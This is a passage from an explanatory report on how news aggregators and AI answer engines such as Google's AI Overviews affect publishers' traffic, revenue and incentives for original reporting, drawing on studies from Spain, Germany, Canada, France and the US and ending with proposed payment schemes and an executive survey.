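Suppose also that readers make 4 million visits a day to columns of this kind, and that cheaper writing doesn't increase that number. Before AI, 100 columns share the visits and make a total profit of $20,000. Afterwards, 4,000 columns share them and make no profit. Published conjecture has risen fortyfold, but readers spend no more time on it and its producers are worse off. A count of articles would then seem to support the hypothesis, even though publishers would have no financial reason to enter the business. The number of columns could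 rise further if some writers want influence and will publish at a loss.

A columnist whom readers seek out by name does much better. If she keeps her 40,000 visits and uses AI to do the research, her profit rises from $200 to $390. Lower production costs help writers who already have an audience, provided their readers don't mind the use of AI.

By comparison, an investigation that costs $20,000 and attracts 300,000 visits would earn $3,000 from advertising, so the publisher would need 170 new subscribers at $100 each to cover the remaining $17,000. If AI answers then took away 40% of the visits, advertising would bring in $1,800 and the publisher would need 182 subscribers, only 12 more. On these assumptions, lost traffic does little harm to a publisher that sells subscriptions, and an investigation remains a reasonable bet.

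That is too optimistic, because the publisher draws its subscribers from its visitors. In the original case, about one visitor in 1,765 subscribed. If the same proportion of the remaining 180,000 visitors subscribe, the publisher gets 102 subscribers and loses $8,000. The loss would be smaller if the readers who disappear were the least committed, as Piano's figures suggest. Piano reported a 31% rise in new-subscription revenue per remaining search visitor. Applying that rise here gives about 134 subscribers and a loss of about $4,800.

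Renewals change the calculation more. If 170 people subscribe in the first year and 80% renew, those 136 renewals bring in $13,600 in the second year. A second investigation that drew the same traffic as the first would then need only 34 new subscribers to bring the total back to 170. Speculative columns don't build up income this way, because each one has to compete afresh with thousands of others for visits.

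Larger projects are much harder to fund. An investigation at the top of Shvadron's range, costing $300,000, would need 2,970 subscribers even with all its 300,000 visits, and only about 17% of people worldwide pay for online news, according to Egan. Small publishers could not take that risk often. Some would drop investigations, as the American papers dropped local politics, and still make no profit from speculation that costs little to produce.

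Lasting profit therefore depends on something that new entrants can't reproduce for $10, such as a recognisable voice, an audience that returns out of habit or trust, or exclusive facts. The facts are the easiest of these to copy, so they pay for themselves only if readers subscribe to the publisher that keeps finding them.

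## What did news aggregators do to publishers and to reporting?

News aggregators such as Google News and Yahoo! News were spreading facts reported by others long before chatbots did. They collect headlines, extracts and links from many publishers and do no reporting themselves. Spain, Germany and Canada have passed laws to make online platforms pay for news, and in each country at least one platform dropped some or all news instead. Researchers could then measure what publishers gained or lost when a platform stopped carrying their news.

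### Substitution and expansion

Like other intermediaries, aggregators can reduce visits to publishers through the substitution effect and increase them through the expansion effect. Visits that reach a publisher through links on other services are called referral traffic.

Athey, Mobius and Pal (2021), in *The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption*, weigh the two effects with a simple model. A reader sets aside a fixed amount of time for news. Without an aggregator, she views *D* pages on publishers' sites in that time. With one, she views *D*′ pages that she finds in the old ways and *G* pages that she reaches through the aggregator's links. She also reads *H* pages' worth of headlines and extracts on the aggregator itself. Publishers gain if

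*D*′ + *G* > *D*

*H* is useful to the reader but brings publishers no visits. She can therefore end up reading more news while publishers lose out.

Aggregators may also change what publishers report. *Competing for Attention on Information Platforms* (Meyer, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2022) summarises two models of this. In Dellarocas, Katona and Rand (2013), outlets may improve their articles to raise their chances of being featured. In Jeon and Nasr (2016), outlets improve quality if the aggregator increases their traffic enough.

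Suppose a better version of a story costs a newspaper an extra $500 and attracts 20,000 more visits from its own readers. If advertisers pay $10 per 1,000 visits, those visits bring in only $200, so the newspaper doesn't write it. If the better version also wins a prominent place on an aggregator, which sends another 40,000 visits, it brings in $600 in total and is worth writing. But a misleading headline might win the same place at no extra cost. Athey and colleagues say the benefit to society depends partly on whether the aggregator encourages better stories or misleading headlines.

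### Google News leaves Spain

Spain's copyright reform made aggregators pay publishers for extracts and did not let publishers waive the fee. Google closed Google News there on 16 December 2014, just before the law took effect.

Athey and colleagues had browsing records from more than 100,000 people in Spain who used Microsoft products. They paired 2,317 Google News users with 2,317 non-users who read similar amounts and kinds of news after the closure, when neither group had Google News. They matched people this way because aggregator users are probably keener on news than everyone else. The paired readers presumably had the same appetite for news, so a gap between them before the closure should show the effect of Google News.

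Before the closure, the Google News users viewed about 20% more news pages than their matches. About half of the difference was Google News's own pages. In the model's terms, if *D* is 100, *D*′ + *G* was about 110 and *H* about 10, so expansion outweighed substitution. The gain was uneven, though:

| Pages that Google News users viewed, compared with their matches | All publishers | Top 20 publishers | Smaller publishers |
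|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | +10% | +2% (not significant) | +26% |
| Articles | +29% | +20% | +45% |
| Home pages | −9% | −14% | +5% (not significant) |

Google News brought large newspapers more visits to articles but fewer to their home pages, where they earn much of their advertising revenue. Suppose a group of readers would give a large newspaper 100 article views and 100 home page views without Google News, and 120 article views and 86 home page views with it. The newspaper loses money if a home page view earns more than about 1.4 times as much as an article view. It also loses some control over which stories its readers see, and Athey and colleagues worry that this gives it less reason to protect its reputation for quality.

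When Google News closed, its users read less breaking news, less hard news (anything except sport and celebrities) and less about subjects that their usual outlets covered thinly. Reading of breaking news on thinly covered subjects fell by almost 70%, while reading of older news on well-covered subjects fell by less than 20%. There was no extra fall for subjects that every outlet covered thinly, probably because an aggregator can direct readers to another newspaper's report but cannot supply one that nobody has written. In this case, the aggregator had enlarged the audience for hard news more than the audience for sport and celebrity news.

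These results come from desktop users over a few months, but a separate study of the closure reached a similar figure. Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil compared 50 Spanish news outlets with French and Italian ones and found that daily visits fell by between 8% and 14%, according to Smith School of Business' *A Google Tax May Be a Bad Idea After All*. Sports and regional outlets lost the most, national outlets lost little and business outlets lost nothing. Advertising revenue also fell, though less on front pages than on the article pages that aggregators link to. This makes it less likely that large newspapers were better off without Google News.

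### Opting out in Germany

Germany's law, which took effect in August 2013, let publishers charge for extracts or waive the fee. Google listed only those that waived it. The publisher Axel Springer refused at first, and Smith School of Business reports that its sites lost a significant number of visits, some of them to rivals that had stayed. It gave in after a removal that Meyer and colleagues say lasted two weeks. A publisher that leaves an aggregator on its own therefore risks losing readers to competitors that stay, a problem Spanish publishers did not face.

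In August 2014, some smaller aggregators, including GMX, Web.de and T-Online, instead removed every outlet that belonged to VG Media, which collects royalties for publishers. Meyer and colleagues compared 57 local news sites that belonged to VG Media with 83 that did not, using traffic from the 18 months before the law passed and the 18 months after the removal.

On average, removal made no difference to visits, but larger local sites lost visits and smaller ones gained them. The estimates imply almost no change for a site with about 790,000 visits a month, and a loss of about 18% for a site with ten times as many.

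Meyer and colleagues explain this with a model in which outlets on an aggregator compete for one another's readers. Off the aggregator, each outlet has its readers to itself. On it, readers are more likely to notice the bigger name. An outlet with *A* readers keeps a share

*A*/(*A* + *B*_P)

of the people who read it for politics, where *B*_P is the number who read its rival for politics. Suppose one outlet has 75% of all readers, the other has 25%, and each has as many politics readers as sports readers. The larger outlet keeps 86% of its readers and the smaller one keeps 40%. After everyone has switched, the larger outlet has 79% of readers and the smaller one has 21%. Removal from the aggregator reverses the change.

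This seems to contradict the Spanish result that small publishers gained most from Google News. One possible reason is that "small" meant different things. In Spain it meant any outlet outside the top 20, which might include papers that would be large by German local news standards. The model also fixes the total number of readers, so it cannot capture growth in readership. In both studies, an aggregator moves readers between publishers as well as to and from them, so an average can hide large gains and losses.

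### The Associated Press disappears from Google News

During a contract dispute between the AP and Google, Google News carried no new AP stories for about seven weeks from 23 December 2009, while Yahoo! News continued to carry them. Chiou and Tucker (2017), in *Content Aggregation by Platforms*, used this difference to test whether people read AP stories on an aggregator instead of visiting newspapers, or went on to look for more.

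The study tracked the sites that people visited immediately after each aggregator. Without the AP's stories, the odds that a Google News user went on to a news site rather than another kind of site fell by 28% compared with the odds for Yahoo! News users. If half of the visits after Google News had gone to news sites, this would cut the share to about 42%. Local sites and well-known, high-quality national ones accounted for the drop. By October 2010, when the AP's stories had fully returned, the odds were 96% above their January level, although much else could have changed in those nine months.

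Google News had been showing quite a lot of the AP's text, so a reader could learn the basic facts of a story about Michigan's economy without leaving the page. The AP stories still prompted people to visit other sites, such as a Detroit newspaper with a fuller account. Overall visits to Google News did not fall during the seven weeks without AP stories, perhaps because that was too short a time for people to notice or bother to switch.

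### Meta blocks news in Canada

Like news aggregators, Facebook and Instagram showed people headlines and links. The Fix's *Canadian publishers are still adapting two years after Meta's news ban* (2025) reports that their owner, Meta, has blocked news on both platforms for Canadian users since 1 August 2023, in response to a law requiring large platforms to pay Canadian media for their content.

In *When journalism is turned off*, Parker, Park and colleagues (2024) studied the first months of Meta's news ban in Canada. National outlets lost about 64% of their Facebook engagement and local outlets about 85%, according to the findings quoted in Pixel Envy's *Preliminary Findings on the Effects of Meta's News Ban in Canada*. Almost half of local outlets stopped posting on Facebook within four months. Engagement with political pages and groups did not change, so people kept discussing politics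 there with less reporting to discuss.

Canadian outlets did not make up elsewhere for the engagement they lost on the blocked platforms. *Old News, New Reality* (Parker, Ross and colleagues, 2024) reports that after a year, their engagement across all social media had fallen by 43%, and people were seeing about 11 million fewer news posts a day. Of 713 local outlets that had been active on social media, 212 were no longer active. Only 22% of Canadians knew about the block, which may explain why so few looked for news in other places.

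The latest measurements come from *The News Canadians Actually See* (Lavigne, Park and colleagues, 2026), which covers almost nine million posts by 856 Canadian news organisations between January 2023 and December 2025. Their posts on X, which has not blocked news, also fell by 55%. TikTok, YouTube and Bluesky only partly made up for the loss. Meta's block can't be the whole cause, since X has made news links less prominent for its own reasons. In the paper's survey, 41% of Facebook users now knew about the block. Most of those who knew had adapted, for example by visiting news sites directly, but about a quarter had changed nothing or turned away from news.

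Lavigne and colleagues are among the few platform researchers to examine the content itself. They used AI to classify the transcripts of 160,000 YouTube and TikTok videos from 2025. News organisations' videos were mostly reporting (80%), while political influencers mixed reporting with opinion and analysis. Influencers made unsourced claims in 76% of cases, compared with 31% for news organisations.

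Losing news organisations would therefore leave a feed with a higher share of opinion. However, the videos all date from 2025, so they can't show how the mixture changed after the block. Influencers also do not always get more engagement than news organisations. During 135 major events, news organisations received 88% of the engagement on TikTok and 68% on YouTube, while influencers received 89% on X.

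### Does it pay to be first?

Aggregators link to the outlets whose stories they display, but rival publishers often copy a story without a link. Copying is therefore a harder test of whether finding facts pays. The best evidence on it comes from *The Production of Information in an Online World*, for which Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017) collected about 2.5 million documents that the main French newspapers, broadcasters, online-only outlets and news agencies published online in 2013. Software grouped the articles into 25,000 news events and searched each article for passages of at least 100 characters that matched an earlier article about the same event.

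On average, a second outlet covered an event 169 minutes after the first, but it did so within 22 minutes in half of cases and within about four minutes in a quarter. Stories from news agencies spread fastest, because agencies send them directly to their customers and some websites post them automatically.

Only about a third of the text was original, so each original passage appeared about three times on average. Much of the copying was legitimate, since outlets pay agencies for the right to reuse their stories. Excluding agencies, an average of 16% of an article's text was copied word for word from rivals. Only 3.4% of articles credited the rival they had copied. The software missed reworded copies, so the true amount of copying was higher.

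Original work did attract a larger audience. Comparing articles about the same event and adjusting for outlet and date, Cagé and colleagues found that an article that was 50 percentage points more original received 40% more shares on Facebook and 17% more on Twitter. They had no view counts for individual articles, so they estimated views from shares, partly using Le Monde data on both. They concluded that original text made up about a third of what outlets published but between 45% and 61% of what people read.

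If a story attracted 300,000 visits across all outlets and advertisers paid $10 per 1,000 visits, it would earn $3,000. If visits were proportional to the amount of text, the original material would earn about $980 of that. On the French averages, it would earn between $1,360 and $1,840. That is substantially more, but still far less than a $20,000 investigation costs, and copies would still earn at least $1,160.

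Several things seem to help the original outlet. Rivals that copied an article took about 24% of the text on average, so readers had a reason to look for the rest. Online news readers used an average of 2.35 of the outlets in a survey, and the reward for originality was larger for outlets whose readers also used many rivals. Reputation may also help, since outlets that copied little and were often copied had about 580,000 visitors a day, compared with 130,000 for outlets that copied a lot and were seldom copied. But rivals could be watching an outlet closely because it already has a large audience.

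The French study is weaker evidence about new facts than it first appears, because its software measured original wording. It counts a columnist who comments on a rival's scoop in fresh words as fully original, just like a reporter who reveals something new. The study does not separate the two, so some of the reward for originality could be a reward for opinion. Only 7% of the events began with an outlet's own reporting, and 1.3% with an investigation. About 85% came from public sources such as governments, companies and sports events, so the average mostly describes how readers treated different accounts of news that anyone could have covered.

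Faster articles were also less original. The fastest 5% were about 26% original and the slowest about 40%. An outlet that follows another's story within minutes has little time to add anything.

Not every publisher was writing for visits. Public broadcasters' text was 39.5% original, compared with 31.6% for private outlets. On politics, outlets whose owners earn their money mainly outside the media were 7.5 percentage points more original than outlets owned by media companies. Cagé and colleagues suggest that such owners may want political influence, and so may benefit when rivals copy their articles. These owners might pay for investigations or for opinion.

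### Visits are not newsrooms

These studies mostly count visits, page views, shares and posts. A newspaper that lost 10% of its visits could hire a columnist, send a reporter to more council meetings or do nothing, and the traffic data would look the same. Athey and colleagues say their evidence does not settle whether aggregators encourage investment in journalism, and suggest measuring that investment through newspapers' spending, staff and published text. Smith School of Business also leaves the effect on quality to future research.

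None of the Google News studies classified articles as reporting or opinion before and after the change. Chatterji and colleagues scored opinion in American news, but they tested the effect of rival outlets, not aggregators. The Canadian block comes closest to showing how publishers responded, and many local outlets stopped posting on social media. That is more like the cuts some American papers made to political coverage after Craigslist than a move into commentary. But an outlet can stop posting on social media and still report on its own site, so this is uncertain evidence about newsrooms.

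The studies' short length is another limit. Spanish publishers had only a few weeks to react in Athey and colleagues' data, and the AP was absent from Google News for less than two months. A publisher would probably need years to decide that investigations no longer pay and to change its staff.

### From links to answers

Aggregators generally helped publishers because their links made it easy to visit an article. An answer engine, an AI system that replies to a question with a written synthesis of sources, can satisfy the reader without a visit. In the Spanish data, a Google News user viewed about 110 pages on publishers' sites and 10 on Google News for every 100 pages viewed by a similar reader who didn't use Google News. If she switched to a chatbot, got 60 pages' worth of news from its answers and viewed 60 pages on publishers' sites, she would read as much as she did with Google News,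 but publishers would get 40% fewer page views from her than if neither service existed. Measurements now show that AI answers in search substantially reduce visits to publishers.

The AP case is a reason for some caution, because readers who could already see much of a story still looked for more. But they had to leave Google News to find a local paper's account. A chatbot can answer a follow-up question from that paper's article, so a curious reader need not visit the paper's site.

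Answer engines may also weaken two things that protected original reporting in France. People who copied an article usually took only part of it, and readers could find the original by moving between sites. The AI models that Bridgman and Owen tested often covered enough of an article to replace it and seldom named the outlet. Readers who don't learn which outlet found a fact can't reward that outlet with a visit, a subscription or a better opinion of its work.

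Small publishers could lose the most from this change, since the Spanish evidence suggests that they gained the most from readers discovering them through Google News. It helped readers most with breaking news and with subjects that their usual newspapers neglected, and a chatbot with web access can now answer questions about both.

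## How much do AI answers take from publishers, and can payments replace it?

In 2024 Google began placing AI Overviews, short AI-written answers based on other websites, above its ordinary search results. A year later it added AI Mode, a search page that works like a chatbot. Many publishers blame these features for falling traffic, but Google's head of search, Liz Reid, has said overall clicks are "relatively stable". Search traffic changes for many reasons, so the best evidence comes from an experiment that randomly chose who saw the overviews.

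### An experiment that hid the overviews

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, studied 1,065 people in the US who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026. Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned them to three groups. Google worked as usual for 396 people. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the space. For the remaining 295, it sent all searches to AI Mode.

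Google produced an overview for about 42% of searches. In those searches, people who saw the overview clicked through to other websites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose overviews were hidden, a 38% drop. According to PPC Land, a June revision raised the estimated drop to 39.8%, and the overviews increased the share of these searches that ended without a visit to another site from 54% to 73%. Where Google produced no overview, both groups clicked about equally often (0.63 and 0.66 times), which suggests that the overviews caused the difference.

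The April draft gives these results for all searches, with or without an overview:

| | Google as usual | Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Searches without such a click | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Satisfaction with Google Search, out of 5 | about 4 | about 4 | 2.9 |

The loss across all searches is about 19%, half the headline figure, because most searches had no overview. Part of that loss comes from searches without an overview, where the small difference was probably due to chance.

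People did not make up for the lost clicks by searching more. Those who saw overviews averaged 98 searches in the two weeks, about five more than the group without them, which is well within the margin of error. Clicks on advertisements, which earn Google money, did not change measurably either.

Google has argued that the visits publishers still get are of higher quality. Agarwal and Sen tested this in the revised paper by measuring how often people pressed the back button, how often they left within ten seconds and how long they stayed. None of these measures differed between the groups, so the visits that overviews prevented were probably as valuable as the rest.

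Hiding the overviews did not make people less satisfied, and over 95% noticed no change or weren't sure. In the interview *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Seufert asked how overviews could change behaviour so much without improving the experience. Agarwal answered that people use whatever is at the top of the page, and are equally happy with links if nothing is above them. He added that a survey at the end of two weeks could miss small gains in convenience. In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model, easier access to existing facts can compensate readers for a loss of reporting. But participants did not report easier access, although nobody tested what they had learned.

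Almost all of the effect on clicks came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of them appeared. Overviews lower down made no difference, but Google chooses the position and may put them lower for questions that people would research further anyway.

The AI Mode results are less reliable because many people in that group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. Those who remained had also not chosen AI Mode, unlike most of its real users. *Google may buy publishers time* (Buttle, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey in which 37% of UK consumers said they would click on a news or media link in AI Mode, compared with 41% in ordinary search and 26% in ChatGPT. The gap between AI Mode and ordinary search is much smaller in the survey than in the experiment, but people are bad at predicting what they will click on.

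The experiment didn't include phones, and the participants were paid volunteers. The two-week test was also short, though Agarwal and Sen then swapped the first two groups and got consistent results from people who kept the extension. Most important for journalism, the figures cover all kinds of searches and websites, including Wikipedia and shops, so they don't show how many readers newspapers lost.

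A Pew Research Center study published in July 2025 looked at more than 68,000 Google searches by 900 US adults. People clicked on a result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of those without, as *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* notes. Only 1% of searches with a summary led to a click on a source inside it. Google called the methodology flawed and the set of queries skewed. It is fair to object that Google may show summaries for searches that would have led to fewer clicks anyway.

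Agarwal and Sen's data can be used to test that objection. Among people who used Google as usual, the comparison Pew made, searches with an overview averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63, a gap of 40%. The randomised comparison gives a gap of 38%, so the kind of question explains very little of the difference, at least on desktop computers.

### How far search traffic has fallen

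The longest records of publishers' traffic come from Chartbeat, whose software thousands of sites use to measure their audiences. *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* (University of Oxford) and *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) give Chartbeat's figures up to November 2025. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives a newer Chartbeat figure. *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) summarises a separate analysis by the trade magazine Press Gazette.

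| Traffic | Period | Change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search visits to over 2,500 news sites | November 2024 to November 2025 | −33% | University of Oxford |
| Google Search visits to publishers worldwide | May 2023 to November 2025 | −21% | Tobitt |
| Google Search visits to hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% | Abu-Fadel |
| All visits to the ten biggest US news sites | July 2024 to July 2026 | −32% | Abu-Fadel |
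| Search visits to CNN | July 2024 to July 2026 | −61% | Abu-Fadel |

The size of the fall depends heavily on the starting month. Going by the first two rows, search traffic in November 2024, the month of a US presidential election, was about 18% higher than in May 2023. Some of the 33% fall was therefore probably news interest returning to normal. July 2024, when Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and Joe Biden left the presidential race, was also unusually busy.

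The 40% fall is harder to explain this way, because July 2025 had no comparable event. It was also twice the previous year's fall, and together they imply a loss of about 52% over two years. *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve* (Reeves, 2026) based its forecast on a 7.1% fall in one quarter of 2025 at eight British publishing groups. At that rate the annual loss would be about 25%, so the forecast may have been too cautious.

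The loss of up to 19% that Agarwal and Sen found is much smaller than the fall in the Chartbeat data. News sites may depend more on the questions that overviews answer, and overviews may do more damage on a phone's small screen. An experiment on Google users also leaves out people who now ask a chatbot instead of searching, and who rarely reach a publisher's site. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that visits from ChatGPT more than tripled in 2025, but chatbots still supplied less than 1% of publishers' page views.

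Traffic from other sources can make up for some lost search traffic. Total page views on the sites Chartbeat measures fell by 6% from 2024 to 2025, according to Search Engine Land, as more people came directly or through messages from friends. Search supplied only 12% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers* (Southern, 2026). Losing all remaining search traffic would therefore directly reduce these publishers' page views by about an eighth on average. They would also lose any further page views from those visitors.

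Some publishers lost far more search traffic than the average. PPC Land reports that small publishers lost 60% of theirs, while larger ones could fall back on recognisable names, apps and newsletters. In *Le Monde Says AI Overviews Haven't Hurt Its Audience So Far* (Southern, 2026), Le Monde says its audience has not fallen since AI Overviews arrived in France. By contrast, UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and that it cut 21% of its staff. AI Overviews existed for only the last of those three years, so they cannot be the whole cause.

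### Which facts have lost their readers?

Early in 2026, Google's AI overviews seemed to have taken little traffic from hard news. MediaPost's *AI Winks At News* reports that the search consultancy Define Media Group found Google's services sending 103% more visits to breaking news, while visits to other content declined. Overviews did not yet appear in Top Stories, the row of news links that Google shows above other results.

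Losses elsewhere fit this pattern. The travel blog The Planet D lost half its traffic in 2024, shortly after overviews appeared. Health charities have also lost visits to long AI summaries, according to *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers* (McPhee, 2026). In the revised experiment, overviews reduced clicks to other sites by 0.26 per search when people wanted information, but had no clear effect when they wanted a particular website or something to buy. The pages most at risk answer questions whose answers rarely change, such as the symptoms of an illness or the best month to visit Lisbon.

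The exemption for news was never complete and is probably shrinking. Overviews already appeared on nearly a quarter of news-related searches in May 2024, according to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). Much of the growth in breaking-news traffic came from Google Discover, a feed of articles on phones, rather than search. Ordinary search's share of news publishers' visits from Google fell from 51% in 2023 to 27% at the end of 2025, while Discover's share rose to about two-thirds.

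*Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Google has also started to replace some publishers' links in Discover with AI summaries of related stories. One summary combined 14 outlets' reports of Jennifer Lopez's appearance at an Ariana Grande concert. Nicola Agius, who manages search and Discover traffic for the newspaper publisher Reach, could open only the article from People magazine. She said the outlets had taken different angles and that she would have read more than one. Define Media Group's figures predate this change. CNN's loss of 61% of its search visits also makes it hard to believe that news organisations are still protected, though CNN publishes much besides hard news.

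If AI overviews have mainly reduced traffic to reference pages, such as a newspaper's guide to visa rules, publishers have lost income from facts that were already widely available. This would still harm reporting, because income from those pages helped pay for work such as court coverage. Craigslist did similar harm by taking the classified ads that also funded reporting.

The shift from search to Discover could also affect what publishers write. People who search have a question and click on articles that seem to answer it. Discover recommends articles based on people's past activity, without a query, so publishers that depend on it have more reason to arouse curiosity. AI could plausibly push publishers toward attention-seeking content this way, but these traffic figures don't show that it has.

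### What opting out can do

Publishers can now keep their work out of AI Overviews and AI Mode with a control that Google introduced and then widened under pressure from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority. Google planned to test the controls in Britain before offering them worldwide, according to Stronach's *Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%*. Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer who campaigns against Google's dominance, told the Guardian that the rules were a first step but gave publishers no way to make money. Publishers that sign Google's new deals give up the right to opt out, according to Tobitt's *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (2026).

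A publisher that opts out of AI overviews regains few of its lost visits, because Google still shows an overview, written from another publisher's report. In an article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen point out that links inside overviews produced only about 8% of clicks in their data, so the publisher also loses few visits by opting out, unless Google ranks it lower in ordinary results.

This problem gets worse when many outlets have the same fact. In the sample of war coverage in *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, an average of about 22 publishers carried each fact or comment that an AI answer used. If nine out of ten publishers opted out, each deciding independently, there would still be a 90% chance that at least one of 22 publishers with the same fact allowed Google to use it. Axel Springer faced the same problem when it left Google News on its own.

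Opting out can work when only one publisher has a fact, because Google then has to do without it or negotiate, at least until another outlet repeats it.

### Why copyright does not cover facts

Copyright gives authors control over what they create, and a reporter does not create the events she reports. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court let a publisher copy names and numbers from a telephone company's directory because facts are not original to the person who collects them, however much work collecting them takes. The rule also has a practical purpose, because if the first newspaper to report a minister's resignation owned that fact, rivals could not report it and would find it harder to check or correct the story.

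American law once came closer to protecting news itself than it does now. In 1918 the Supreme Court stopped the International News Service from taking the AP's fresh stories from bulletin boards and early editions and selling them as its own. Later courts have applied this "hot news" doctrine narrowly.

Publishers therefore have a stronger case against AI companies when they can show that a system copied their wording. When the New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, it included examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. A publisher can also object that a company copied a whole article to extract its facts. US courts that decide whether such copying is fair use consider, among other things, whether the new product replaces the original in the market. Agarwal and Sen suggest their experiment may be relevant to that question, but say it does not establish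 whether any particular use is legal.

Even if publishers won completely in court, AI companies would have to pay for their text but not for the facts in it. If one newspaper charged a high price for its article about a court ruling, an AI company could license a cheaper report of the same ruling or read the court's own website. With 22 suppliers, a newspaper that does expensive reporting has to compete with the cheapest rewrite.

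Publishers have also used competition law against Google, arguing that it abuses its power over search. The US judge Amit Mehta dismissed claims by Penske Media, which owns The Verge, and the education company Chegg, and rejected a proposed class action by Arkansas newspapers. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025.

### Selling access

Some AI companies pay publishers for licences. Even if the facts are free, a licence can be worth paying for because it gives the company reliable access to text and archives and reduces the risk of a lawsuit. Google says about 400 publishers, including the Washington Post, CNN and the Financial Times, take part in its pilot programme for licensing news for use in AI. It is also reportedly testing payments for content in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but has not published the terms.

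Agarwal and Sen think licensing could replace some advertising revenue, but not the chance to turn visitors into subscribers. In the earlier example of a $20,000 investigation, losing 40% of the visits cost the publisher $8,000, of which $1,200 was advertising revenue. A licence fee equal to the lost advertising revenue would cover 15% of the loss.

Large publishers are also better placed to negotiate. Sen told Seufert that smaller outlets might lose the most, and Seufert argued that a niche publisher has too little material to interest Google in a deal. The outlet with the best coverage of a town's planning disputes could therefore receive neither visits nor payment.

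Other schemes let publishers of any size charge. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, introduced pay-per-crawl, a system that lets a site charge an AI company each time the company fetches a page. Amazon has built a similar system. These charges have little to do with a fact's value, because a company can fetch a page once and use the fact in many answers. Cloudflare has since replaced pay-per-crawl with payment per citation, according to PPC Land. Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, announced in February 2026 with the AP, Condé Nast and others, is also meant to pay according to use.

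### Paying for each fact

Payment by use doesn't settle who should be paid when many outlets report the same fact. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, by economists and computer scientists at Microsoft and several universities, proposes software that breaks every article into short statements. "News blocks" record events, such as an attack or a vote, while "commentary blocks" contain opinions, quotations and context. The software merges matching statements from different outlets into one entry, which lists every outlet that published the statement and when. An AI system writes its answers from these entries and cites the ones it used, so working out the payments only requires looking up the cited entries.

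The researchers tested this with almost 2,000 searches about the US-Iran war that people made within one hour on 28 June 2026. The articles came from 1,375 publishers, and a typical answer used about 11 statements. On average, 35 publishers carried each cited news block, but fewer than six carried each commentary block. 10.5% of news blocks had a single publisher, compared with 49.3% of commentary blocks.

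They compared several rules, including an equal split between all the outlets that carried a statement and payment only to the outlet that published it first. Suppose an AI company pays $1,000 for using a fact that 35 outlets carried. An equal split gives each outlet about $29, including the one that spent months on the story. If the company paid the same amount for a columnist's remark that nobody repeated, the columnist would get the full $1,000. Sites that restate news for 0.3 cents an article would also have an incentive to copy the story for a share of the money, and each new copy would reduce everyone else's share.

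The results show how much the rule matters to "premium" publishers, the 137 established outlets with large newsgathering operations:

| Rule | Premium share of payments for news | Premium share of payments for commentary |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 38% | 48% |
| First to publish | 49% | 52% |

Under an equal split, a scheme designed to support reporting would pay these outlets more for commentary than for news, because other outlets copy commentary less. That would encourage the move toward opinion that the hypothesis predicts. The effect on opinion columns may be weaker than these figures suggest, since commentary blocks include quotations that reporters obtained.

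Paying the first publisher rewards scoops, and it raised one premium outlet's share from 0.62% to 4.70%. But about a third of the contributing publishers would receive nothing, so they would have little reason to join. The ten best-paid outlets would take 35% of the money instead of 23%. The rule also depends on publication times, which are often missing or inaccurate. One specialised website rose from 95th place to fourth, and the researchers think this happened only because its recorded times made it look early. An outlet that finds a fact can also lose the payment to one that publishes it a few minutes sooner.

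Neither rule works if the payer looks only at the articles its system retrieved for a single answer, because telling an original from a copy requires a record of the whole news market. With only the retrieved articles, 86% of the cited statements seemed to have only one publisher each, and every rule produced almost the same payments.

The proposal doesn't specify how much AI companies should pay in total. For a rough estimate, suppose they replaced only the advertising revenue that other websites lose. In the April draft, each overview prevented about 0.23 visits, which are worth 0.23 cents at $10 per 1,000 visits. Divided among 11 statements, that is about 0.02 cents each. To recover $20,000 spent finding an exclusive fact, an outlet would need the fact to appear in more than 90 million answers, even if the outlet received the full payment each time. If 35 outlets split the payment equally,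 the fact would have to appear in more than 3 billion answers. Advertising never covered the cost of most investigations, so payments that only replace it won't either.

The payments also don't depend on whether a statement is true. The researchers consider this a minor problem because fabricated news makes up a tiny share of what people read, but the problem could grow if publishers responded to the payments. A columnist who invented a theory about a secret deal between Washington and Tehran would be its first and only publisher, and so would collect the full amount under either rule whenever an AI answer cited it.

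## What have publishers and content farms done with AI so far?

Publishers have so far had to respond to AI without a payment scheme that comes close to covering the cost of reporting. Executives have described their plans, and researchers have measured some of what publishers then did.

### What news executives planned

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, asked 280 media leaders which kinds of journalism they planned to do more or less of, and published the answers in January 2026 in *Journalism, Media, and Technology Trends and Predictions 2026*. The balance in the table is the percentage planning more minus the percentage planning less. The last column gives the range of percentages that could produce that balance.

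| Kind of journalism | Balance | Leaders planning more |
|---|---|---|
| Original investigations | +91 | 91% to 95% |
| Contextual analysis | +82 | 82% to 91% |
| Opinion | +55 | 55% to 77% |
| General news | −38 | 0% to 31% |
| Service journalism | −42 | 0% to 29% |

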